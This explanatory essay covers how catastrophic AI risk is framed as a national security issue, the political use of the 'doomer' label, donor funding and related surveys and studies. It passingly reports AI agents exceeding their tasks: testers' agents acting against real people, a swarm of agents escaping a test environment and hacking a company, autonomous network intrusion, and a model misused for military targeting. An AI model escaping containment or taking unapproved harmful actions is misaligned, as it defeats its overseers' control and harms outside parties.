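# Catastrophic AI Risk as a National Security Issue: The Argument, the "Doomer" Label and the Politics

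## What is the dispute about, and who is called a "doomer"?

A growing number of scientists, company executives and officials warn that artificial intelligence could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war. Some warn of human extinction, while others present the danger as a national security problem, comparable to hostile hacking or biological weapons, without predicting humanity's fate. Opponents often call both groups "doomers", a mostly pejorative word for someone who warns that AI could cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The dispute is partly about facts, above all what AI systems can already do, and partly about how to describe the danger, which affects which part of a government takes it up.

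### Two ways of stating the worry

The best-known extinction warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published on 30 May 2023. According to the statement, mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organisers deliberately kept the text short. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the gravest risks. In a forum announcement, *Statement on AI extinction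 signed by AGI labs, top academics*, they said they hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can hold in public without seeming extreme.

Security agencies warn about AI in different terms. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that the latest models could "autonomously compromise a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Two OpenAI models had broken into a well-protected imitation of a company network without human help. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, responded with practical advice, telling organisations to deal with software flaws within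 hours, adopt passkeys and take offline any old systems they cannot maintain.

People can check a claim of this kind, and testers can state its limits. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models' cyber safeguards were off during the test. Eight months earlier, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI had admitted that it could not say whether an earlier model would succeed against well-defended systems. It then built a harder target. Nobody can run an equivalent test of the claim about extinction, because that claim concerns systems that do not yet exist.

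The two worries overlap a good deal. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, named AI-designed bioweapons among the routes to disaster when he explained the 2023 statement, as Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. But a model that can break into a company network is a long way from one that could end humanity, and the UK AISI test did not examine the steps in between. So a reader can accept the December finding and still reject the 2023 statement. This is much of the security version's appeal to advocates who want sceptical officials to listen.

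### The basic terms

A *frame* is a choice of which features of a problem to stress, and it suggests who should deal with the problem and how. For example, describing a hacking model as a weapon suggests that the defence ministry should handle it, while describing it as a faulty product suggests that the courts should.

*Catastrophic risk* means the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties or national economic damage, short of ending humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reports an example from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In September 2026, he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Existential risk* is the chance that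 humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a warning about this risk from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board the same month. He wrote that people would "permanently lose control" of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, if they built it without better ways to make it follow human intentions.

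The two main routes to such harm are misuse and loss of control. In *misuse*, people use an AI system to do harm. Townhall's *Anthropic Just Dropped a Bombshell Report* (2026) says that an operator in Iran had Anthropic's model Claude help compile "targeting handbooks" on US naval forces. In *loss of control*, an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the institute's agents took sustained action against real people, which their task did not call for.

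A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time; in December 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra was one. A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do in a field such as hacking or biology. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers used a benchmark that measures how often a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a dangerous task with an AI system than without it, for instance how much further a biology student gets towards growing a virus with a chatbot than with a search engine. A model's performance on its own does not show how much uplift it provides. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that UK AISI did not measure in December how much the OpenAI models would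 help a human attacker.

### What "doomer" can mean

The word lumps together people who think extinction plausible, people who think it very likely and people who think it unavoidable.

The 2023 signatories committed themselves only to the view that extinction is plausible enough to justify real sacrifices to prevent it. Researchers call their estimates of the risk "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, Axios reports, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20 per cent. Hinton therefore thinks humanity is at least four times as likely to avoid extinction from AI as to suffer it, so "doomer" describes him poorly. The published numbers are also hard to compare because they cover different periods and outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims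 their makers intend), gives more than 10 per cent for extinction within the next decade. Amodei's 25 per cent is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Inside a laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but outsiders interpret it as they would the odds of a plane crash.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation that works on existential risk, think human extinction is very likely on the present course. MIRI has written that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals will want to "disempower and wipe out humanity", either as its aim or as a side-effect (quoted in Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025, *The Stories We Govern By*). They have not given up, however, and MIRI asks governments to build an international "off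 switch", a means of halting AI development everywhere.

To many listeners, however, the word suggests giving up. In arguments about climate change, a "doomer" is often someone who believes that the worst is coming and that trying to prevent it is pointless. Few people who work on AI risk believe that about AI. The confusion is harmful because an official who mistakes a warning for fatalism has no reason to ask what the speaker wants done.

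In politics, the label is applied more broadly. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, in Dossier, an opponent's newsletter, ties Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI to a "doomer" project to control the technology, although both run companies that build it. A Townhall article uses "doomerism" for the debate over hostile states' misuse of Claude, even though it calls that threat real. Not everyone means the term as an insult. Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, uses it for a "small but influential community" of researchers and policy experts, and his interviewees include Hinton and Bengio. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even friendly use makes people think less clearly, because a view that becomes part of someone's identity is hard to discuss. People worried about AI risk also label their opponents, as in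 The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*.

A simpler objection to the word "doomer" is that it confuses how likely someone thinks disaster is with what that person wants done about it. Someone who puts the odds at 5 per cent may favour halting AI development, while someone who puts them at 30 per cent may want to build quickly so that a less careful rival does not succeed first.

### The parties

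AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems might fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. They work at universities, non-profits, government institutes and AI companies, and they disagree about how likely such harm is and whether the companies should slow down. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly backed his warning and stayed at the company.

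Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Its donors have funded much of the work on AI risk, so the movement overlaps with safety research, though many safety researchers have no tie to it. Its name has become a political target. During the September 2026 debate, the US Defense Department promised "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a graphic it posted, the Los Angeles Times reported.

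Accelerationists hold that AI should advance as fast as possible and that restraint is the greater danger. Their best-known text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen. The title of a magazine column by Doescher (2026), *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, expresses a national version of this view. Not everyone who opposes regulation is an accelerationist. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, told AI companies in September 2026 that he would support their decision to slow down if their models frightened them, but he objected to a government approval process.

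A fourth group, mostly scholars and activists, puts present harms such as surveillance, biased software and exploited labour first, and often regards talk of extinction as a distraction. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is a prominent example. After raising chatbot addiction before an audience, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained that she keeps seeing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction", according to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*.

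National security professionals work in defence, intelligence, cyber security and biodefence. They usually ask what an attacker could do, with what resources, and which defence would stop it. They don't need an opinion on extinction to answer these questions. Haigh's reaction to the December test is typical. Help Net Security reports that he called the result a significant step up, but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

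Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three of these outlooks, using one manifesto-like text for each. They treat the outlooks as "sociotechnical imaginaries", the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for the shared pictures of the future that people attach to a technology.

| Text | What it fears | Who should act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligence that disempowers or kills humanity | Governments together, with expert guidance | A worldwide halt or strict control |
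| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Stagnation and regulation | Entrepreneurs and markets | Faster building, fewer rules |
| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | Technology that entrenches inequality | Affected communities | Community-led research, and refusal to build harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts share a kind of determinism. Each treats the future as settled unless people adopt the author's own remedy, and this narrows the choices that policymakers consider. The criticism fits MIRI less well than they suggest. They call MIRI's account "fatalistic", but a forecast of disaster unless governments act is conditional, and the same pages describe the action that MIRI wants. Three texts are also a small sample, which Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge by describing their results as a snapshot.

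Their alternative is to treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses and test them against evidence, much as a capability evaluation does. Existential-risk advocates can reply that regulators of nuclear power learned from accidents, whereas a society that loses control of a superintelligent system may not get a second chance. The study raises this problem but does not resolve it.

### Why the choice of frame matters

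The table has no row for national security. Security arguments can support more than one of these outlooks, so framing AI risk as a security issue can have practical effects that the people using that frame don't intend.

In the US Congress, the subject of a bill largely decides which committee takes it first. A bill about weapons and foreign adversaries tends to go to the armed services or intelligence committees, and one about unsafe products to the commerce committees. Agencies also divide work by subject. UK AISI consulted the NCSC when it built its hardened network, and NCSC staff then turned the result into advice on patching and passwords. A labour ministry would have had little to contribute. Legislators choose expert witnesses by subject too, calling virologists about an engineered virus and civil-rights lawyers about biased hiring software.

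The proposed remedies differ just as much. Axios reported that by mid-September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had attacked outside organisations, Senator Bernie Sanders spoke of AI's "extraordinary dangers" and proposed a ban on superintelligence. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wanted government auditors inside the laboratories and a federal "kill switch" for rogue agents. Sacks saw the issue as one of product liability and pointed to the damages a company would face after a serious cyberattack.

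President Biden's 2023 executive order set a technical threshold for regulating AI models: 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that this equates computing power with danger and sidelines harms to workers and the economy. They do not trace how such ideas reach officials, whether through lobbying or the press, so their examples show that narratives and policies are similar but cannot establish that one caused the other.

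Treating AI as a national security issue can lead to opposing policies. Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton urged Democrats to treat AI as an acute national security crisis that calls for regulation. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium on national security grounds, arguing that China would overtake the United States. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once an administration treats American primacy in AI as a security imperative, it can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* (Sanger and Volz) reports that when a reporter asked President Trump that September whether AI leading to human extinction concerned him, he said it did not. He said he was concerned about the position the country would be in "if we don't win AI".

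## How did "doomer" become a way to dismiss warnings about AI?

"Doomer" began as one of several mocking internet nicknames modelled on "boomer", and meant a gloomy young person who had given up on the future. Social media users later applied it to people who feared advanced AI, few of whom called themselves doomers. In 2023, accelerationists began using it for almost anyone who wanted AI development to slow. Many of these accelerationists followed "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, an online movement whose name is a play on effective altruism.

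### From slang to Washington

In September 2023 Politico ran a headline about "Silicon Valley doomers" shaping the AI plans of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. A month later Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described a similar network in the United States. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, placed the fellows, including one with each of the three senators who led on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND, a think tank with long ties to the government, more than $15 million that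 spring for work on AI and biosecurity.

The critics Politico quoted, mostly academics and ethics experts, worried about neglected harms, market power and conflicts of interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals and did not select fellows for their belief in long-term risks. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though the document also said that it valued ideological diversity. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that allows non-profits to pay for fellows in Congress and the agencies.

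Naked Capitalism told the story more crudely that same October, under the headline *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023). Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in the capital within months, most with links to effective altruism.

In December 2023, Schumer held a Senate forum entitled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", where he asked the participants for their p(doom). The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* later reported this with disapproval. Omaar, an analyst at the think tank Center for Data Innovation, took part as a sceptic. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar argued that new technologies often prompt claims that humanity has acquired a power beyond its control, and that dogmatic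 narratives should not drown out practical discussion.

### The Gladstone report

The Daily Beast published its attack in March 2024, the same week that Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, released *Defense in Depth*. The State Department had paid $250,000 for the report. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) framed its argument almost entirely in terms of national security. They feared that someone might steal a powerful model from an American company and use it as a weapon against the United States, or that a company might lose control of its own system. They thought competition made both dangers worse because it pushed companies to put speed before security.

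The security argument had already helped Edouard and Jeremie Harris find a government office to take up AI risk. They had been briefing officials since 2021. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reports that many of those officials agreed about the risks but thought another department should deal with them. The brothers eventually found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose staff already handled chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

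Harris and colleagues proposed that the executive branch start with temporary safeguards, including export controls on the AI supply chain, an observatory to follow the technology and a task force to oversee the rules. Congress would then create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to license the development and deployment of advanced models. Congress would also set up civil and criminal liability for damage caused by AI and define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. Finally, the United States would seek an international agency to verify that countries kept to the safeguards, and a joint regime with allies to limit the spread of the technology.

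The most contentious proposals were in the body of the report. According to TIME, it recommended that Congress outlaw training AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power. It also recommended that the authorities urgently consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models (the numbers that make up a trained system), possibly with jail for offenders. One example set the computing limit just above the level used for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who shares Gladstone's fears, thought such thresholds were too aggressive. In the comments on his *On the Gladstone Report*, Gladstone replied that every number was only an example of how a regulator might calculate a limit. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat the examples as proposals anyway.

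The Daily Beast described the report as the work of "new age ideologues" who believed that AI would become conscious and wipe out humanity. Edouard Harris and his colleagues did not base their argument on consciousness; they used "loss of control" to mean that a system had become so capable that people could no longer contain it. The article tied Harris to effective altruism by citing his presence on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people worried about AI, and his past collaboration with MIRI, though he had denied being an effective altruist. It also said that Paul Christiano, who was about to join the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), saw a 50/50 chance that AI would wipe out humanity. A social media post reproduced in the article gave that figure as the chance of doom once AI reached human-level intelligence.

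The article's claims about the politics were better supported. Mark Beall, the report's third author, had left Gladstone to start a political action committee called Americans for AI Safety, and launched it the day the report came out.

So making a security argument for a security bureau did not protect its authors from the label. Their wording was partly responsible, because they defined "catastrophic" risks to include human extinction, and journalists put that possibility first, as Egan did in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. The remedies probably mattered more, because a ban enforced with prison sentences alarms people who publish open models, whatever danger it is meant to prevent. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a security think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the computing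 limit without some outside shock.

Some responses to the report were more favourable. On the conservative blog Hot Air, *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* (2024) told readers that somebody ought to be paying attention. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), the data scientist David Bader found "a lot of hype" but also "real-world threats". Mowshowitz agreed with most of the findings but thought they would not convince an informed sceptic. That June, Gladstone AI (2024) released a condensed version of the report, "The National Security Policy Guide for Congress", which asked legislators to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection.

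### The label in the White House

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, brought the word into government. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his reasons. Sacks wrote that doomers had expected one model to improve itself so fast that it left every rival behind, but the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He said open models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. He expected many specialised applications instead of one all-powerful system, and thought people would remain essential because models needed constant prompting and checking.

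In October Sacks shifted his criticism from the forecasts to the people making them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay comparing building AI to growing something that its makers do not fully understand. Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending public rules to a company's advantage. He also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

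By November he was writing of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of rich effective altruists who, he claimed, had paid to turn Americans against AI. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he called this pessimism a "self-inflicted injury". He warned that the United States could lose the AI race in a "fit of pessimism", citing a possible 1,200 state AI laws and Senator Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). By then the accusation also covered people whose complaints had nothing to do with extinction.

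President Trump went further on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He blamed opposition to AI and data centres on a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and warned "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware, the Los Angeles Times reported. The Defense Department's "Americanism, not effective altruism" graphic, which also promoted an "AI-First" policy, was part of the same dispute. Over thirteen months, people who warned about AI had been accused first of being wrong, then of acting in bad faith, and finally of disloyalty.

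Trump's posts did not consistently deny the danger. He also claimed credit for stopping AI companies, and Amodei in particular, from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson complained that "fearmongering" would disrupt the global governance of AI, although the alarm supposedly pleased the Chinese government.

### Have the predictions failed?

Sacks was right in August 2025 that no single model had pulled far ahead of the rest. But Harris and colleagues feared competition and the spread of AI capabilities, because when more companies compete, they hurry more and there are more models to steal or misuse. The market Sacks found reassuring is close to what they feared. His evidence counts against the story of a sudden takeover by one system, but it does little to answer their security argument, which did not depend on one company pulling ahead.

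Later events have undercut another of his claims. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero" when it came to setting their own objectives, and that people had to check their output at every turn. Less than a year later, OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked a private company. The agents were nowhere near superintelligent, but they took a long series of harmful steps that nobody had approved.

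People who warn about AI have also made mistakes, usually by expecting trouble too soon. In August 2022 Clark predicted that AI would make malware "extremely bad", probably within one or two years. AI's cyber capabilities did become alarming, but most of the testing and incidents that persuaded governments came in 2026. Gladstone asked staff at leading AI companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and Egan reports answers from 4 to 20 per cent. No such incident happened, but that does not refute the estimates, since even the highest left an 80 per cent chance that none would. Gladstone warned that the figures were informal and probably biased, and nobody should have relied on them much.

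The extinction forecast has not failed, but nobody can test it yet. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asked Politico what the claims rested on, how likely they were and how certain anyone could be. Specialists disagree on these questions too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent likened forecasts of steady tenfold improvements to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's habit of extrapolating from the number of transistors on a chip. Another thought the biggest risk was that people would rule out catastrophe as impossible. It is therefore fair to call the extinction claim "speculative", but the word does not suit a warning about hacking that testers can check.

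### Do the warners profit from regulation?

AI companies could plausibly gain from alarm. Altman urged Congress to introduce a licensing system, but Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with one, so it would entrench the existing giants. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs on the richest developers and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Both have a point, because a rule that exempts small models leaves most start-ups alone but can still deter a newcomer who wants to compete at the frontier.

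The charge of regulatory capture fits Clark awkwardly, though, because in June 2023 he had publicly opposed licensing on the grounds that it "looks like picking winners". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Albergotti also cites the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are truly worried but still calls the company hypocritical because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem while it builds the technology.

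Other critics suspect a financial motive. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI, and seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion, according to The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*. The dates alone do not show that the essay attracted investors. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that cigarette companies defended themselves by casting doubt on evidence of harm, whereas AI companies flood the debate with future risks. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from tobacco, noting that executives who dominate a policy debate have typically played down the dangers of their products. If both alarm and reassurance can serve a company, its public statements are weak evidence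 of its motives, and its lobbying on particular bills would reveal more.

The danger could be real even if the people warning about it had a financial motive. Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and many academics who signed the 2023 extinction statement had no AI company to protect. If a financial interest disqualified a speaker, it would also count against Sacks, whose firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he joined the White House. Sacks later argued that AI companies want to slow down because they fear product-liability claims. That undercuts the president's "hoax" claim, because a company needs to fear damages from a huge cyberattack only if its models could help to cause one.

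### Do a few donors manufacture the concern?

Sacks based the "Doomer Industrial Complex" on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports Weiss-Blatt's main finding, that a small circle of donors has put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce that risk. Weiss-Blatt names Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud. Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest source. She sees the result as an "inflated ecosystem" run from the top down, not a grassroots movement.

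Weiss-Blatt is a committed opponent of these groups. Her *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) accused a documentary of misleading viewers by setting Yudkowsky beside a leading computer scientist. But other sources support her claim that the funding is concentrated. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, which people in the field compile for one another, calls Open Philanthropy, since renamed, the biggest funder "by far". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose staff have testified to Congress about AI risk, got $97 million from the foundation in two grants and had almost no other funding when Politico investigated.

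These figures show that much of the field depends on a few donors, and that its size doesn't measure independent agreement. Without Moskovitz's donations, there would be fewer AI safety researchers and fewer reports. But the figures don't show that donors control what the recipients conclude. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the map includes university laboratories, non-profits and blogs that use similar language without necessarily coordinating. The $1 billion, a thirtieth of what Anthropic raised in a single funding round, also wasn't all spent on publicity, since some of it paid for technical research at AI companies.

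Little evidence supports Sacks's further claim that "propaganda money" turned the public against AI. He cites a survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. But the two countries' very different media, politics and economies could also explain the gap. At Davos, Sacks himself observed that optimism about AI was lower in Western countries generally, which makes American donors a less likely explanation.

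Politico's account of influence on officials is more convincing. *lukeprog's quick takes*, by a commenter on Open Philanthropy's grants, makes a similar point from inside the movement, crediting most concrete progress to dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years and little of it to "splashy public communications". Behind-the-scenes influence deserves scrutiny even if the warnings are correct. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. But influence varied by office. An aide said the Horizon fellow on the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding.

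### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Scholars and activists who put present harms first have a different argument against talk of extinction, which is that it draws attention away from those harms. *Nature* took this position in a 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied by asking why society should not care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them. Senator Cory Booker took a similar line in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, where he was concerned about "existential things" but stressed that AI was already sorting people's job applications.

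In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. To keep the style uniform, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

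The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests, and a dash means Hoes and Gilardi give no figure.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
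| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and mostly did not make them less worried about present harms. The exception was the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction (P = 0.051) and was not reproduced in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This is also relevant to Sacks's theory about the public, since alarming headlines can shift opinion a little, but ordinary people's main worries about AI are not the ones the donors emphasise.

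The participants saw only five headlines, and they were not legislators. Venkatasubramanian's version of the distraction argument concerns Congress, which he said might give technology one burst of attention and then move on. If so, time spent on doomsday would be lost to other problems, even if every voter still cared about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory agendas.

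Swoboda and colleagues examine that institutional question by setting out the argument in steps. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract people from present harms. The philosophers ask whether each effect exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

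Swoboda and colleagues find most of the links in the argument weak. Investment in generative AI did soar, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what we would expect if the argument were right. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as extreme dangers. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", but concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias might put effort into cleaning training data, which might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

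One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The philosophers' evidence is weaker than their reasoning. They rely heavily on a single earlier analysis for trends in public attention and funding, and the few laws they cite cannot show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Their strongest point is that alarm about one danger of AI can lead people to look harder at the others, so the total amount of attention is not always fixed. Venkatasubramanian's worry assumes that it is fixed, which is more plausible in Congress, where time for technology is limited, than among the public.

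## How is the national security argument built?

The national security argument starts from what AI systems can do now and who might misuse them. Its advocates word it in different ways, but most versions come down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests show that an AI model has a certain capability, such as finding unknown flaws in software.
2. The capability would help someone carry out a threat that governments already recognise, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon.
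3. Hostile states, terrorists or criminals will obtain the capability.
4. Defences against it will not be ready in time.
5. Protecting the public from such threats is the state's job.
6. Therefore the state should test the most capable models, secure them against theft and restrict access to their most dangerous capabilities.

None of these steps involves superintelligence, consciousness or a probability of extinction, so someone whose p(doom) is zero can accept them all. Two long-standing critics of environmental alarm come close to doing so in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. They doubt that AI will soon be conscious, but write that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". The Dossier's *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn't Exist* fiercely attacks "doomers" but accepts that engineers must test and monitor powerful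 AI and sometimes restrict it.

However, the argument involves forecasting. Only the first premise is a test result. The third and fourth are predictions, though they cover months or a few years, so people will find out fairly soon whether they were right.

### Catastrophe without extinction

In *Catalyzing Crisis* (June 2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, tried to give the argument a clearer vocabulary. They complained that the public debate focused either on bias and discrimination or on extinction, and overlooked the dangers in between.

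They classified crises by how well a state can respond. Local authorities handle emergencies, and regional authorities handle disasters. A catastrophe requires a response from the highest levels of government, which cannot control it at first, and causes large losses of life or economic output. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. By these definitions, national governments have to manage a catastrophe, but they could only try to prevent an existential event.

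Breakthrough Journal criticises a 2025 RAND study of possible routes to extinction for ruling out nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads to kill everyone. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people. Drexel and Withers concentrated on catastrophes short of extinction that the US government already treated as priorities, including biological attacks, financial meltdowns and nuclear escalation. They thought an AI catastrophe was especially likely to start in China, because the Communist Party was speeding up AI development, had a record of mishandling crises and censored news of accidents.

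CNAS also conceded in 2024 that AI did not yet alter existing catastrophic risks "in any one domain to a significant degree". The national security argument therefore lacked a strong first premise at the time, and CNAS had to rely on where the technology seemed to be heading.

### The Ball and Buchanan article

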